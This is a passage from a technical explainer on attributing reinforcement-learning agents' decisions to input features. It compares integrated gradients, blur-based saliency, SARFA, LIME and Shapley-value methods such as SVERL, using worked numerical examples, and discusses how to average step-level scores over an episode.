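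Several remedies replace the single baseline with many. Expected Gradients averages the scores over baselines drawn from the data. According to *FRInGe* (2026), this makes the scores more stable and less dependent on any one baseline. *Enhancing Visual Feature Attribution via Weighted Integrated Gradients* (2025) argues that some baselines are more relevant to a given input than others, and weights them accordingly. It also says that no rigorous theory identifies the best baseline. Averaging the three engine scores above gives a stable score of 0.50, but this score depends just as much on the choice of speeds. For an agent, the pool of baselines also depends on which states its policy visits.

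It seems better to choose a baseline that fits the question. Someone who wants to know why the lander fired now and not a second ago can use the state from a second ago as the baseline. Both states occurred, although the points on the line between them may not have.

Integrated gradients can give diffuse maps in very large networks. *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* (Makowski, Gode et al., 2026) found this in four policies that navigate buildings from camera images and written instructions. Depending on the policy, 42% to 52% of the pixels that integrated gradients scored in the top 1% lay in regions that people had marked as important, compared with 48% to 66% for a perturbation method. Makowski and colleagues suspect that the gradients fade as they pass back through the network's many layers. However, agreement with human markings measures plausibility rather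 than faithfulness, so the diffuse maps could still be the accurate ones.

### Blurring part of the picture

Greydanus and colleagues built their method for agents that play Atari games from the screen. It blurs a small area of the current frame, runs the network on the blurred frame and measures how much the output changes. The blurred frame is

I′ = I ⊙ (1 − M) + B ⊙ M

where I is the original frame, B is a fully blurred copy, ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel, and M is a soft spot that is close to 1 at the chosen location and fades to 0 around it. The agents' networks output both the logits z of the policy and an estimate V of the state value, the return the agent expects from that state. Each gets its own map:

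S_policy = ½‖z(I) − z(I′)‖² and S_value = ½(V(I) − V(I′))²

Greydanus and colleagues computed a score for every fifth pixel in each direction, which takes 256 blurred copies of each 80-by-80-pixel frame.

Greydanus and colleagues remove a feature by blurring it rather than covering it with a grey square, because a square adds edges and colours of its own. Blurring the ball in Pong, for instance, gives the policy less precise information about where the ball is. The score therefore measures how strongly the outputs change when local detail is lost. Squaring the difference in outputs removes its sign, so a high score doesn't show whether a feature counts for or against the chosen action.

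Blurring makes sense for pixels because neighbouring pixels show neighbouring places. Xiong and colleagues also list the method for states made up of separate numbers, and describe the perturbation as a Gaussian blur. But in the lander's state, tilt is listed between vertical velocity and rotation speed, and mixing those three numbers has no physical meaning. Replacing tilt with the tilt from another state is easier to interpret.

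In Space Invaders, the policy map highlighted one alien first, and the value map highlighted it later, when the agent's shot was about to earn a reward. In Pong, as the agent prepared a winning shot, the policy map highlighted the agent's paddle and very little else, not even the ball. Greydanus and colleagues concluded that the agent had overfitted to a predictable opponent and hardly needed to track the ball.

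The low score could also arise because these agents have a memory and the method blurs only the current frame. If the memory already contains the ball's position and speed, blurring the ball now will change little, even if the policy's action depends entirely on where the ball is. The low score therefore shows only that the policy doesn't need the ball in this frame, which doesn't mean it ignores the ball.

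### State value and action preference

The choice of output matters even more when an agent acts on Q-values. The state value V(s) is the average of the Q-values, weighted by how likely the policy is to take each action. The advantage of an action is the difference between its Q-value and the state value:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

An agent that always takes the action with the highest Q-value needs only the differences between actions to make its choice.

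Suppose a driving agent has Q-values of 3 for steering left, 2 for going straight and 1 for steering right, so it steers left. The state has three features: a low-fuel light, an open lane on the left and a truck on the right. Hiding the fuel light raises all three Q-values by 2. Hiding the open lane lowers the value of steering left to 1, and hiding the truck raises the value of steering right to 4.

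| Hidden feature | New Q-values (left, straight, right) | New action | Change in chosen Q-value | Change in all Q-values, ½‖ΔQ‖² | Change in advantage | SARFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel light | 5, 4, 3 | Left | 2 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Open lane | 1, 2, 1 | Straight | 2 | 2 | 1.33 | 0.62 |
| Truck | 3, 2, 4 | Right | 0 | 4.5 | 1 | 0.48 |

The fuel light has no influence on the steering, yet it gets the highest score when the method compares all the Q-values. The change in the chosen action's Q-value is no better a guide to the action, since it gives the fuel light 2 and the truck 0, although only removing the truck would change what the agent does. Both sets of scores accurately describe how the agent rates its situation, but they are unfaithful as explanations of why it steers left.

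The problem is likely to be severe in practice because the differences between actions' Q-values can be tiny. In *Dueling Network Architectures*, the Q-values of the best and second-best actions in the game Seaquest differed by about 0.04 on average, while the average state value was about 15. A perturbation that changes a state value of 15 by 1% shifts the Q-values by 0.15, almost four times the average gap between the top two actions.

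Huber, Limmer and André (2022) point out in *Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* that people often ignore this ambiguity when they apply saliency maps to agents with Q-values. When they use the blurring method on such an agent, they replace the logits with the list of Q-values, which gives the formula in the table's fifth column. They recommend different methods for explaining the state value and the choice of action.

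Explaining the advantage is a natural solution, but the result depends on how the advantage is defined. If the agent always takes the best action, the state value equals the highest Q-value, so the advantage of the chosen action and its gradient are zero in every state. Huber and colleagues avoid this by subtracting the unweighted average of the Q-values instead, as in the table. However, an action the agent would never take can still affect the score. If the Q-value of steering right falls from 1 to −5, the advantage of steering left rises from 1 to 3, but the choice between left and straight is as close as before. For an agent that always takes the best action, the gap between the best and second-best Q-values is a more direct measure of how close the choice is.

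### SARFA's specificity and relevance

Puri and colleagues designed SARFA, the method behind the chess maps described earlier, to explain one particular action. It takes the agent's Q-values before and after a perturbation and turns both sets into shares with the softmax function. The share of the chosen action â is

P(s, â) = exp(Q(s, â)) / Σ exp(Q(s, a))

The specificity term is the fall in this share, Δp = P(s, â) − P(s′, â), where s′ is the perturbed state. The relevance term measures whether the perturbation also rearranges the other actions. It leaves out the chosen action, computes the shares of the rest before and after, and measures the difference between the two sets with the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, which is 0 when they are identical. Then K = 1/(1 + D), and the final score is the harmonic mean:

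S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

The harmonic mean is low whenever either term is low. Hiding the fuel light doesn't change the share of steering left, which stays at 0.67, so Δp and S are both zero. Hiding the open lane lowers that share to 0.21 without changing the balance between the other two actions, so Δp = 0.45 and K = 1, which gives S = 0.62.

SARFA lets the user choose what replaces a removed feature. Puri and colleagues removed pieces from the chessboard and blurred patches of the Atari screen. Removing a piece can make a move illegal, so the formula compares only moves that are legal both before and after the removal. The score is undefined for the piece that makes the move being explained, because the move is impossible without that piece.

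The specificity term fixes the problem with the fuel light, but the relevance term is harder to defend. Hiding the truck lowers the share of steering left by 0.42, nearly as much as hiding the open lane. It also changes the relative shares of the other two actions, so K is 0.55 and the score falls from 0.59 to 0.48. But the truck is a good reason not to steer right, and the agent would steer right if the truck weren't there. Puri and colleagues intend this reduction. In their chess position, removing a black pawn makes a different bishop move more attractive, and they consider the pawn irrelevant to the move the program played. The pawn does, however, help explain why the program preferred one move to the other.

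Of the ways tested to combine the terms, the harmonic mean agreed best with the pieces that chess experts had marked, which is again evidence only of plausibility.

SARFA's scores also depend on the scale of the rewards. If an agent has two actions whose Q-values differ by 1, and a perturbation reverses the difference, the score is 0.63. If they differ by only 0.04, as in Seaquest, a reversal scores 0.04, even though the agent switches actions in both cases. This matters less for ranking features within one state than for comparing states or averaging over an episode.

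### LIME's local linear fit

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced for classifiers, hides many features at once. It first divides the input into parts that can be present or absent. For an image, these are patches of similar pixels. It then hides random sets of parts, runs the model on each altered input and fits a linear formula to the outputs:

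g(z) = w₀ + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + …

Each zᵢ is 1 if part i is visible and 0 if it is hidden. LIME fits g by minimising the weighted squared error Σ k(z)(f(z) − g(z))², where f is the model's output. The factor k(z) = exp(−D²/c²) gives more weight to altered inputs closer to the original, where D is the distance between them and c sets how quickly the weight falls as D grows. LIME also limits the number of non-zero weights in g to keep the explanation short.

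In LIME, the weight wᵢ measures how much the presence of part i adds to the output f, averaged over the altered inputs that count as nearby. Ribeiro and colleagues greyed out missing patches, while Huber and colleagues made them black. For a policy, f can be the probability or the Q-value of the chosen action, and with Q-values LIME has the same fuel-light problem as the other methods.

LIME acts as a small surrogate for a single decision. Unlike with many other scores, one can measure how well its linear formula fits, and a poor fit suggests that no list of weights will describe the decision well. Ribeiro and colleagues note that some behaviour can't be expressed as the presence or absence of parts, such as a classifier labelling sepia-toned photographs as retro. A Pong policy that responds to the distance between ball and paddle poses a similar problem, because hiding the ball doesn't show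 what the policy would do if the ball were closer.

Sundararajan and colleagues add that the output may barely change across the altered inputs, which is also a problem for gradients when the policy is confident. Widening the neighbourhood helps, but a linear formula is then less likely to fit.

### Features that hide each other

Blurring, SARFA and plain changes in Q-value all perturb one feature at a time, so they miss redundancy between features. In the earlier example, the vehicle turns right with probability 1 if it sees a right arrow, "10 miles" or both, and with probability 0.5 if both are hidden. Hiding only one of them therefore doesn't change the probability.

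LIME can detect the redundancy because some of its altered inputs lack both features. If all four combinations of hidden and visible features count equally in the fit, the arrow and the distance each get a score of 0.25. But LIME gives less weight to inputs further from the original, and the combination that reveals the redundancy, with both features hidden, is the furthest. If hiding one feature halves an input's weight and hiding both reduces it to a sixteenth, each feature's score falls to 0.07.

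Integrated gradients restores both features together along the line, so it also gives 0.25 to each if both are missing in the baseline and the network treats them symmetrically. The split can be less intuitive when the features are unequal. Sundararajan and colleagues consider an output equal to the smaller of two inputs, which are both 0 in the baseline and have actual values of 1 and 3. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the smaller input, while Shapley values split it equally. They call preferring one result over the other "somewhat subjective".

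Redundancy is a practical concern for agents because information about the past often reaches them by several routes. Makowski and colleagues blurred the stored images in the memory of their navigation policies. A policy that also writes out its reasoning was less sensitive to the blurring than one that stores images the same way but doesn't write out its reasoning. They suggest that the written text made up for the damaged images. Kim and Park found a similar effect over time in their robot arm. Among pairs of inputs that could partly substitute for each other, the later input contributed about 3.3 times as much when Kim and Park had replaced the earlier one.

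Hiding features in groups takes more computation for some kinds of state than for others. The lander's eight features have only 256 possible combinations of hidden and visible, so one can test them all. An Atari frame divided into 256 patches has 32,640 pairs alone, so Makowski and colleagues hide random groups and average the effects of all the groups that contain each part of the input. This can detect some redundancy, but each part's score also includes the effects of whatever was hidden with it.

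### New methods for robots and language-model agents

Recent methods adapt the old formulas to policies with more complicated structures. *GRAF-VLA* (Agrawal, Stefanidis and Iosifidis, 2026) explains robot policies that refine random noise into a movement over several steps. It scores the camera images, the words of the instruction and eight numbers describing the robot's state. These scores explain the sum of the squared action values over all the refinement steps. For the robot's state, the method multiplies each feature by its gradient, sets negative results to zero and converts the rest into shares.

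Multiplying a feature by its gradient is the same as computing integrated gradients with a zero baseline and evaluating the gradient only at the actual state. It therefore has both weaknesses described above: the score is zero where the network's output is flat, and a joint whose reading is zero scores zero. Squaring the action values also makes the scores explain the size of the movement more directly than its direction.

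The last step of the calculation shrinks the differences between the eight features. Agrawal and colleagues multiply each feature's share by the relevance of the robot's state as a whole, which is at most 1, and apply a softmax to the results. If the state's relevance is 0.1 and one feature has the entire share, that feature scores 0.136 and the other seven score 0.123 each, so a reader would think that all eight mattered about equally.

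For agents built on language models, a method can score inputs much larger than a pixel or a word. *The Why Behind the Action* (2026) divides an agent's history into observations and actions, such as a user's request, a retrieved document or a tool call, and scores each as a whole. This suits a developer who wants to know which document led the agent to take an action.

*From Outcome to Representation* (2026) applies the idea of integrated gradients to a different output, the expected reward of a language model's answer, and scores internal parts of the network instead of its inputs. Whether an answer is correct has no gradient, so the method estimates the gradient of the expected reward from sampled answers, as reinforcement learning does. The scores add up to the difference between the expected reward with the original internal values and the expected reward with baseline values, usually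 zeros or averages.

*Leveraging Reward Consistency for Interpretable Feature Discovery in Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) argues that explanations of agents should generally focus on reward. A car that steers left by 0.12 avoids an oncoming vehicle just as well as one that steers left by 0.15, so a method that tries to preserve the exact angle may highlight details that don't affect the outcome. Yang and colleagues instead train a second policy to mask the input while leaving the reward unchanged.

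Another objection to methods based on actions is that they would give the same explanation for two agents that move right in the same state, even if one is catching a ball and the other is avoiding a different ball. This argument is weaker. If the agents respond differently when one of the balls is moved, perturbing that ball will reveal the difference. If they respond identically to every change, they use the same features, and only their tasks differ.

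## What do Shapley values explain: the action, the return or a prediction?

Shapley values are based on hiding features in every possible combination, so they can credit redundant features that methods hiding one feature at a time miss. They can divide any quantity measurable for each combination among the features, such as the probability of an action, the return, or an estimate of the return. A feature can matter a lot for one of these quantities and not at all for another.

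### The formula and its axioms

Lloyd Shapley proposed the values in 1953 as a fair way to divide what a group of players earns together. The calculation needs a number v(C) for every possible group C, which is what that group would earn without the other players. The Shapley value of player i is

φᵢ = Σ [|C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n!] × [v(C and i) − v(C)]

where n is the number of players, |C| is the size of the group, and the sum covers every group that doesn't include i. The second bracket is the change in earnings when i joins the group. The first is the share of all possible joining orders in which exactly the members of C come before i. The result is the same average over all orders that TreeSHAP computes for trees.

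Beechey and colleagues give the example of a parliament with 100 seats, where two parties hold 49 each and a third holds 2. No party can pass a law alone, but any two can. If the parties join a coalition one at a time, the second to join turns a defeat into a win, and each party is second in a third of the possible orders. All three therefore have a Shapley value of 1/3, even though one has only 2 seats.

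To explain a model, one treats the features as players and the model's output as their earnings. Shapley proved that his formula is the only one that satisfies four conditions, or axioms:

- Efficiency: the scores add up to the difference between v with every feature visible and v with every feature hidden.
- Symmetry: two features get the same score if revealing either one always has the same effect.
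- Nullity: a feature gets zero if revealing it never changes v.
- Linearity: if v is a weighted sum of two other games, each feature's score is the same weighted sum of its scores in those games.

Dividing the total equally among all features would satisfy every axiom except nullity, so nullity does a lot of the work.

A trained policy has no defined output when some of its inputs are missing, as *ReShap* also notes, so one has to choose a definition of v(C). One option is to train a new policy for each set of visible features, but Beechey and colleagues object that the new policy might fail to learn and would in any case solve a different problem from the original. Another is to put a special placeholder in the hidden slots, but if the placeholder never appeared in training, nothing has taught the policy to treat it as "unknown". Beechey and colleagues instead average over states.

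### Three games for one agent

Beechey, Smith and Şimşek introduced the SVERL framework in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023) and extended it in 2025. The extended version distinguishes between explaining the agent's behaviour, the outcome of that behaviour, and predictions of the outcome. Each has its own characteristic function, v(C).

For behaviour, v(C) is the average probability of the action over all states that share the visible features' values:

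v(C) = E[π(S, a) | S_C = s_C]

Here π(S, a) is the probability that the policy takes action a in state S, and s_C denotes the values of the visible features. The average weights each state by how often the policy visits it. Beechey and colleagues prove that no other rule based on the same visible features approximates the original action probabilities with lower mean squared error. For a policy that outputs a movement, they average the movement itself.

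Averaging actions doesn't work when an agent chooses from a list. If left is action 1, straight is 2 and right is 3, the average of left and right is straight. Some earlier studies explained the action's number using such averages, so SVERL uses probabilities for these agents.

For outcomes, v(C) is the expected return when the agent has to act on the visible features alone in the state being explained. In every other state, it sees all the features and follows its usual policy, so any change in the return comes from decisions made in that one state.

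For predictions, v(C) is the average estimated return over the states that share the visible values. The agent still sees everything, and only the person or network estimating its return lacks information.

The vehicle that follows road signs shows how much Shapley values for the action, the return and a prediction can differ. As before, its two signs read "right, 10 miles" and "left, 2 miles", and it visits each junction equally often.

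| Quantity | Both hidden | Only arrow visible | Only distance visible | Both visible | Arrow's score | Distance's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First junction: probability of turning right | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| First junction: return | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| First junction: predicted return | 8.5 | 8 | 8 | 8 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Second junction: probability of turning left | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
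| Second junction: return | 4 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Second junction: predicted return | 8.5 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The arrow's score of 0.25 at the first junction is the average of 0.5 when it is revealed first and 0 when it is revealed second. Its score for the return is zero because both roads are equally long. Its score for the predicted return is negative because someone who sees the arrow learns that the vehicle still has two turns to make, and each turn lowers the return by one point.

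The column for "only distance visible" is rather odd because it is calculated as if the vehicle, which ignores the distance, could still find its way by it if the arrow were hidden. The reason is that the arrow and the distance always go together on its route. If we assume instead that the vehicle turns at random without its arrow, the arrow gets the full 0.5 for the turn and 5 points for the return at the second junction, and the distance gets zero for both. Beechey and colleagues work through both versions and stress that the scores depend on which assumption is used.

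A feature's Shapley value can be positive for one quantity and negative for another. In a small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, an agent has to find a two-letter code made of As and Bs. It guesses AA and learns that exactly one letter is in the right place. The code must be AB or BA, so the agent tries BA. The clue has a large positive Shapley value for this guess and for the return, since it rules out a code. But it has a large negative Shapley value for the predicted return, because a clue of zero would have left BB as the only possible code.

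A negative score for the return also doesn't mean that the trained agent would do better without the feature. Beechey and colleagues describe a grid where the agent should move east from one square and north from every other. In a neighbouring square on the same row, showing the agent only its row raises the chance of a useless move east from 1/7 to 1/3, and the expected return falls from 6.83 to 6.5. The row's score is −0.17, but the trained agent always sees its column too, so it never makes this mistake.

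### Why explaining a value function explains a prediction

Several researchers have applied SHAP, a popular software package for Shapley values, to an agent's value function, which estimates the return from each state. Beechey and colleagues argue that the results don't show which features help the agent do well. SHAP hides a feature by averaging the value function's estimates over several states, but each estimate is for an agent that acts with all its features visible. The calculation therefore doesn't account for how the agent would behave without the feature.

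They demonstrate this with a grid where the best move is always north. The return is 8 from the two squares in the lower row and 9 from the two squares above them. With both coordinates hidden, the average estimate is 8.5. For an agent in the lower row, revealing the row lowers the estimate by 0.5, whether or not the column is already visible, so the row's score is −0.5. But the agent would move north whichever coordinates are hidden, so its actual return stays at 8 and the row's score for the outcome is zero.

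Explaining the value function can also miss features that matter. A perfect noughts-and-crosses player facing a perfect opponent always draws, so the estimated return is zero in every position and every square gets a score of zero. In one position, the opponent has two marks in a line and the agent has to block the third square or lose. The outcome game gives those two marks the highest scores, because an agent that couldn't see them would often fail to block.

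Scores for predictions can still give useful hints about behaviour. In a game with two dice, the agent may re-roll either die and wins if the total reaches 10. The best policy keeps fives and sixes. For a roll of 3 and 6, the 3 scores −0.22 for the predicted return and the 6 scores 0.23. Beechey and colleagues found that in every state of this game, a die gets a negative score exactly when the policy re-rolls it. The scores match the policy because a low die lowers the predicted return and the agent can replace it. The agent on the grid has no such choice about its row, and the same kind of score is misleading there.

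### What should replace a hidden feature?

SVERL normally averages over states that are consistent with the visible features, which gives *conditional* Shapley values. The main alternative keeps the visible values and takes the hidden ones from a randomly drawn state, even if the combination makes no sense. This gives *marginal* Shapley values. Conditional Shapley values are also called observational, and marginal ones interventional (*Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, 2022).

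*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) shows the difference with the function f(x₁, x₂) = x₁. Each input is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and x₂ is always a copy of x₁. Suppose both are 1. When both are hidden, the average output is ½.

Under the conditional treatment, revealing x₂ = 1 also reveals that x₁ = 1, so the expected output rises from ½ to 1. If x₁ is already visible, revealing x₂ changes nothing. The score of x₂ is the average of these two changes, ½ and 0, which is ¼, even though the function does not use x₂. In general, its score is x₁/2 − ¼.

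Under the marginal treatment, revealing x₂ does not change the distribution used for x₁, so the expected output stays at ½ and x₂ scores zero. However, the calculation has to evaluate f at (1, 0), a state that never occurs. This does no harm here because f ignores x₂, but a neural network might output anything at such a state.

The table includes two more functions. All three give the same output whenever x₂ is a copy of x₁, and the scores are for the state where x₁ = x₂ = 1.

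| Function | Conditional scores of x₁ and x₂ | Marginal scores of x₁ and x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | ¼ and ¼ | ½ and 0 |
| x₂ | ¼ and ¼ | 0 and ½ |
| x₁ × x₂ | ¼ and ¼ | ¼ and ¼ |

Conditional scores depend only on the functions' outputs in states that occur, so they can't distinguish the functions. Marginal scores can, but only because they also use outputs in states that don't occur. The dispute is mainly about whether using those outputs is a strength or a weakness.

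Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, think that evaluating a model on impossible inputs is a weakness, since its outputs on them may be meaningless. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) gives the example of a classifier that labels any picture with many random black pixels as a dog. If the explanation method blacks out pixels, this quirk will distort the explanation of every real picture of a dog.

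Frye and colleagues tested the two treatments on artificial data. They generated 10,000 points with 20 features each. In a normal point, all 20 features are noisy readings of the same hidden value, 0 or 1. In the 1% that are outliers, the first five features are readings of the opposite value. After training a detector that identified every outlier, the researchers counted an explanation as correct if those five features got the five highest scores. Marginal scores were wrong for a quarter of outliers at the lowest noise level and for two-thirds at the highest, and conditional scores were wrong far less often. The marginal method makes more errors because it mixes features from different points. This breaks the correlations between features, so the method compares each real outlier with many artificial ones.

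This is good evidence that marginal scores can explain poorly why a point is unusual. It is weaker evidence about faithfulness, because the "correct" answer is based on how the data were generated, not on how the detector works. A detector could identify every outlier while relying mostly on two of the five features.

Their other experiment used a network that predicts from census data whether someone earns more than $50,000. They trained a second version to avoid depending on the person's sex. It made the same predictions as the original for 98.5% of people, but its marginal score for sex, averaged over the data, fell to zero, while its conditional score stayed about the same. Frye and colleagues conclude that marginal scores can hide bias, and a model can indeed discriminate through features that reveal a person's sex. But if someone edits only the entry for sex on a form, the second network's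 output will presumably hardly change, as the marginal score, unlike the conditional score, correctly predicts.

Janzing and colleagues defend the marginal treatment on causal grounds. They argue that a program's inputs cause its output, however the corresponding things in the world are related. To measure the effect of one input, we should therefore set it to a value and leave the others distributed as they normally are, which gives exactly the marginal formula. Merely observing the input's value would also change what we should believe about the other inputs. Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, also concludes that the conditional treatment is unsound as an account of causes.

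Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, add a practical objection to conditional scores. Suppose every value in a state is unique, as when speeds and angles have many decimal places. Revealing any single feature then identifies the state completely, so the feature revealed first gets all the credit. Averaging over all orders therefore gives every feature the same score, whatever the model does. Treating nearby values as equal avoids this, but the scores then depend on what counts as nearby. In their test on a diabetes model, seven of the ten features had no influence on the output but still received nonzero conditional scores.

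*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) offers a third treatment, which also counts the indirect effects a feature may have by changing other features. For example, raising a lander above the pad would also lift its legs off the ground. This treatment needs a causal model of how the features affect each other. *Causal versus Marginal Shapley Values for Robotic Lever Manipulation* (2021) applied it to a robot trained by reinforcement learning. Causal Shapley values suit someone who wants to know what would happen if the situation changed, rather than if only one sensor reading changed.

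*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) suggests that the choice should depend on the purpose. In its comparison, marginal scores were the better guide to changing a model's prediction, and conditional scores were better at finding the truly relevant features in genetic data. This seems right. Someone who wants to know which inputs a policy uses should generally prefer marginal scores, because conditional scores can give credit to features the policy ignores, such as the colour of a van. It is still worth checking how much the marginal scores depend on states that could never occur. Conditional scores are a good measure of how much an observer could learn about the action from each feature.

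### What the axioms guarantee

The axioms apply only after somebody has chosen v. They rule out some bad ways of dividing credit, and they are often presented as a reason to trust Shapley values over other scores. But conditional and marginal scores both satisfy all four axioms, as do SVERL's scores for behaviour, outcomes and predictions. Sundararajan and Najmi conclude that the proof of uniqueness loses its meaning when so many different Shapley values are available.

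Nullity guarantees a feature a score of zero only if revealing that feature never changes v. It is the axiom people are most likely to misread, because they take it to mean that any feature the policy ignores will get zero. In the example with the copy, revealing x₂ changes the conditional v, so a score of ¼ doesn't violate the axiom. Janzing and colleagues point out that the axiom holds for the game but fails for the function being explained, which is the one we care about.

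Choosing the right v doesn't solve every problem. Suppose a policy's only input is tilt, which is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1 and is currently 0.

| | Tilt −1 | Tilt 0 | Tilt 1 | Average | Score of tilt at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A: probability of firing | 0 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Policy B: probability of firing | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

Both policies get the same score, and because there is only one feature, there is no dispute about hidden features. Yet if the tilt rises to 1, policy A almost certainly fires and policy B never does. The score compares the current output with the average output, so it can't show what a policy would do in any other particular state.

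*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) proves a much more general result of this kind. It covers methods, including SHAP and integrated gradients, whose scores add up to the change in output and which treat features separately when they don't interact. If the model could be any member of a moderately rich class, using these scores to infer how it behaves on changed inputs is not guaranteed to beat random guessing. Stronger assumptions about the model or the data can restore a guarantee. For instance, the scores would be far more informative if the policy were known to be nearly linear. Without such knowledge, one has to change the inputs and see what the policy does.

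Beechey and colleagues also caution that Shapley values do not reveal causal mechanisms or an agent's internal reasoning. Their own work shows how easy it is to over-interpret the values. In a taxi example in their 2023 paper, they accidentally swapped the scores of the x and y coordinates and interpreted the result using only some of the combinations of features. They corrected this in 2025.

### Computing the values for larger agents

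Each additional feature doubles the number of combinations, and each combination requires an average over states. A 4-by-4 game of Minesweeper has 16 features, 65,536 combinations and about 175,000 states. Beechey and colleagues describe it as close to the limit for exact calculation. An agent with 36 features would need almost 69 billion combinations per explanation.

Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, train neural networks to estimate the values instead. One of the two main parts of their method, FastSVERL, is the characteristic model, which estimates v(C). It receives a state with some features masked and learns to predict the action probability that the policy would give for the full state. Different states can look the same once masked, so its best prediction is the average of their action probabilities, which is the conditional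 v(C) that SVERL uses.

Once trained, the Shapley model outputs the scores of all features for a new state in a single step. Each training step draws a random set of features C and adjusts their scores so that they add up to roughly v(C) − v(∅), where v(∅) is the value with every feature hidden. If the sets are drawn with the right probabilities, the Shapley values are the best solution. A final correction spreads any remaining difference equally over the features, so that all the scores add up to exactly the value with nothing hidden minus v(∅).

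Explaining the return requires another network, because hiding features changes what the agent does and therefore its return. This network learns the return for each state and set of visible features. It can train on new runs in which the agent acts on partial information, or on old runs. Using old runs was faster in the experiments, but it works only if they cover the states that the agent would reach with features hidden.

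To measure the error, Beechey and Şimşek used a version of Mastermind with 8 features and 53 states, where they could compute exact values. Over 20 runs, the mean squared error fell below 0.01 for the behaviour's v(C), the outcome's v(C) and the outcome scores. Errors carried over from one network to the next, so scores based on estimated values of v(C) were less accurate than scores based on exact ones. A mean squared error of 0.01 corresponds to a typical error of 0.1, which would be large for a behaviour score of 0.25, so an error below 0.01 doesn't by itself show that the method ranks the features correctly.

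They also varied the number of states and features in the task. With the number of features fixed, the training needed for a given accuracy grew roughly as a power of the number of states. Adding features while keeping the number of states fixed made little difference. In much larger versions of Mastermind, with 24 to 36 features and between 43 million and 280 billion states, the training needed hardly changed with the size of the game. The characteristic model for behaviour needed 1.1 to 1.3 million updates and the Shapley model 0.7 to 0.8 million.

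This is encouraging about the amount of computation needed but doesn't establish accuracy, because nobody can compute the exact values for games this large. Beechey and Şimşek say that a low training error for the Shapley model shows only that it agrees with the characteristic model, including any mistakes in that model.

Beechey and Şimşek illustrate the largest version with one explanation, which they find sensible. The agent had to find a four-letter code made of As, Bs and Cs. It had guessed AACA, CCCC, CBCC and BCCC, and was about to guess CCCB. The highest scores went to features of the last three guesses, whose clues establish that the code has one B and three Cs. The first guess scored about zero, and they call it redundant by this point.

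But the first guess isn't redundant, because the other three leave both CCBC and CCCB possible. The clue for AACA was one correct letter in the right place, so the third letter is C and the code must be CCCB. The low score may still be accurate, since the agent might try CCCB next whatever the first clue was, or the approximation may be wrong. One could find out by changing the clue to one correct letter in the wrong place, which would make CCBC the answer, and seeing whether the agent changes its guess.

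A faster variant drops the characteristic model. Whenever training needs v(C), this variant uses the policy's output in one randomly chosen state that shares the visible values. These estimates are noisy but right on average. In the small Mastermind game, this halved the total training time for behaviour scores and matched the accuracy of training with exact values of v(C). It saved little time for outcomes, where learning the returns takes up most of the training time.

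Explaining an agent that is still learning takes many updates to the explanation networks for each update to the policy. In Beechey and Şimşek's experiments, the error for predictions rose sharply whenever the policy improved quickly if there were only one or two updates, while 10 or 50 kept it fairly low. Giving more weight to actions that the final policy would also take reduced the error from using old experience, but fresh runs of that policy were still more accurate. They ran everything on one workstation with a single high-end graphics card but didn't record how long the experiments took.

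All their experiments use games and grids where each feature has a limited set of values. Tasks like LunarLander have continuous speeds and angles, so two recorded states will almost never share a value exactly, and the variant that needs less computation will have nothing to sample from. Beechey and Şimşek suggest learning a model of which states the policy visits. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) addresses the same problem for ordinary prediction models by using networks already trained on many tables of data to estimate the hidden part. Any such estimate adds its own errors to the scores.

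## How are scores for single steps combined into a score for an episode?

A LunarLander episode of 200 steps produces 1,600 importance scores, one for each of the eight features at every step. Beechey and colleagues note that so many scores are hard for a reader to take in, so people usually average them. The choice of average can reverse the ranking of two features or give every feature a score of zero. Averaging also can't recover what the step scores leave out, such as a feature's effect on which states come later.

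### Four averages

Let φᵢ(sₜ) be the score of feature i in the state at step t of an episode with T steps.

- The signed mean is (1/T) Σ φᵢ(sₜ). It measures whether the feature raises or lowers the output on balance.
- The mean absolute value is (1/T) Σ |φᵢ(sₜ)|. It measures how far the feature typically moves the output, in either direction.
- The visit-weighted mean is Σ d(s)φᵢ(s), where d(s) is the share of its time that the policy spends in state s. It describes the policy's behaviour in the long run instead of in one episode, and it can use signed or absolute scores.
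- The importance-weighted mean is Σ I(sₜ)|φᵢ(sₜ)| / Σ I(sₜ), where I(s) measures how much depends on the choice of action in state s. It gives more weight to a feature's influence on decisions with high stakes.

Visit weighting matters when episodes differ in length. Suppose a lander crashes after 50 steps in one episode and lands safely after 250 steps in another. The crash episode counts for half of the final score if we average each episode separately and then average the two results, but for only a sixth if we weight states by visits. Someone investigating crashes may prefer to average over the crash episodes alone.

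When the scores are estimates, random errors tend to cancel in a signed mean as the number of steps grows, but not in a mean of absolute values, where every term is positive or zero. If a feature's true score is always zero and the estimates have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, its mean absolute value will be about 0.08 however many steps we include. A feature that the policy ignores can therefore outrank one with a small but real influence.

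### Why signed means cancel

Signed means can fail completely. Take SVERL's conditional Shapley values for the probability of one fixed action a. In each state, the scores of all the features add up to the action's probability there minus its average probability:

Σᵢ φᵢ(s) = π(s, a) − E[π(S, a)]

If we average both sides over the states the policy visits, weighted by how often it visits each one, the right-hand side becomes the average probability minus itself, which is zero. The averages of the features' signed scores must therefore add up to zero.

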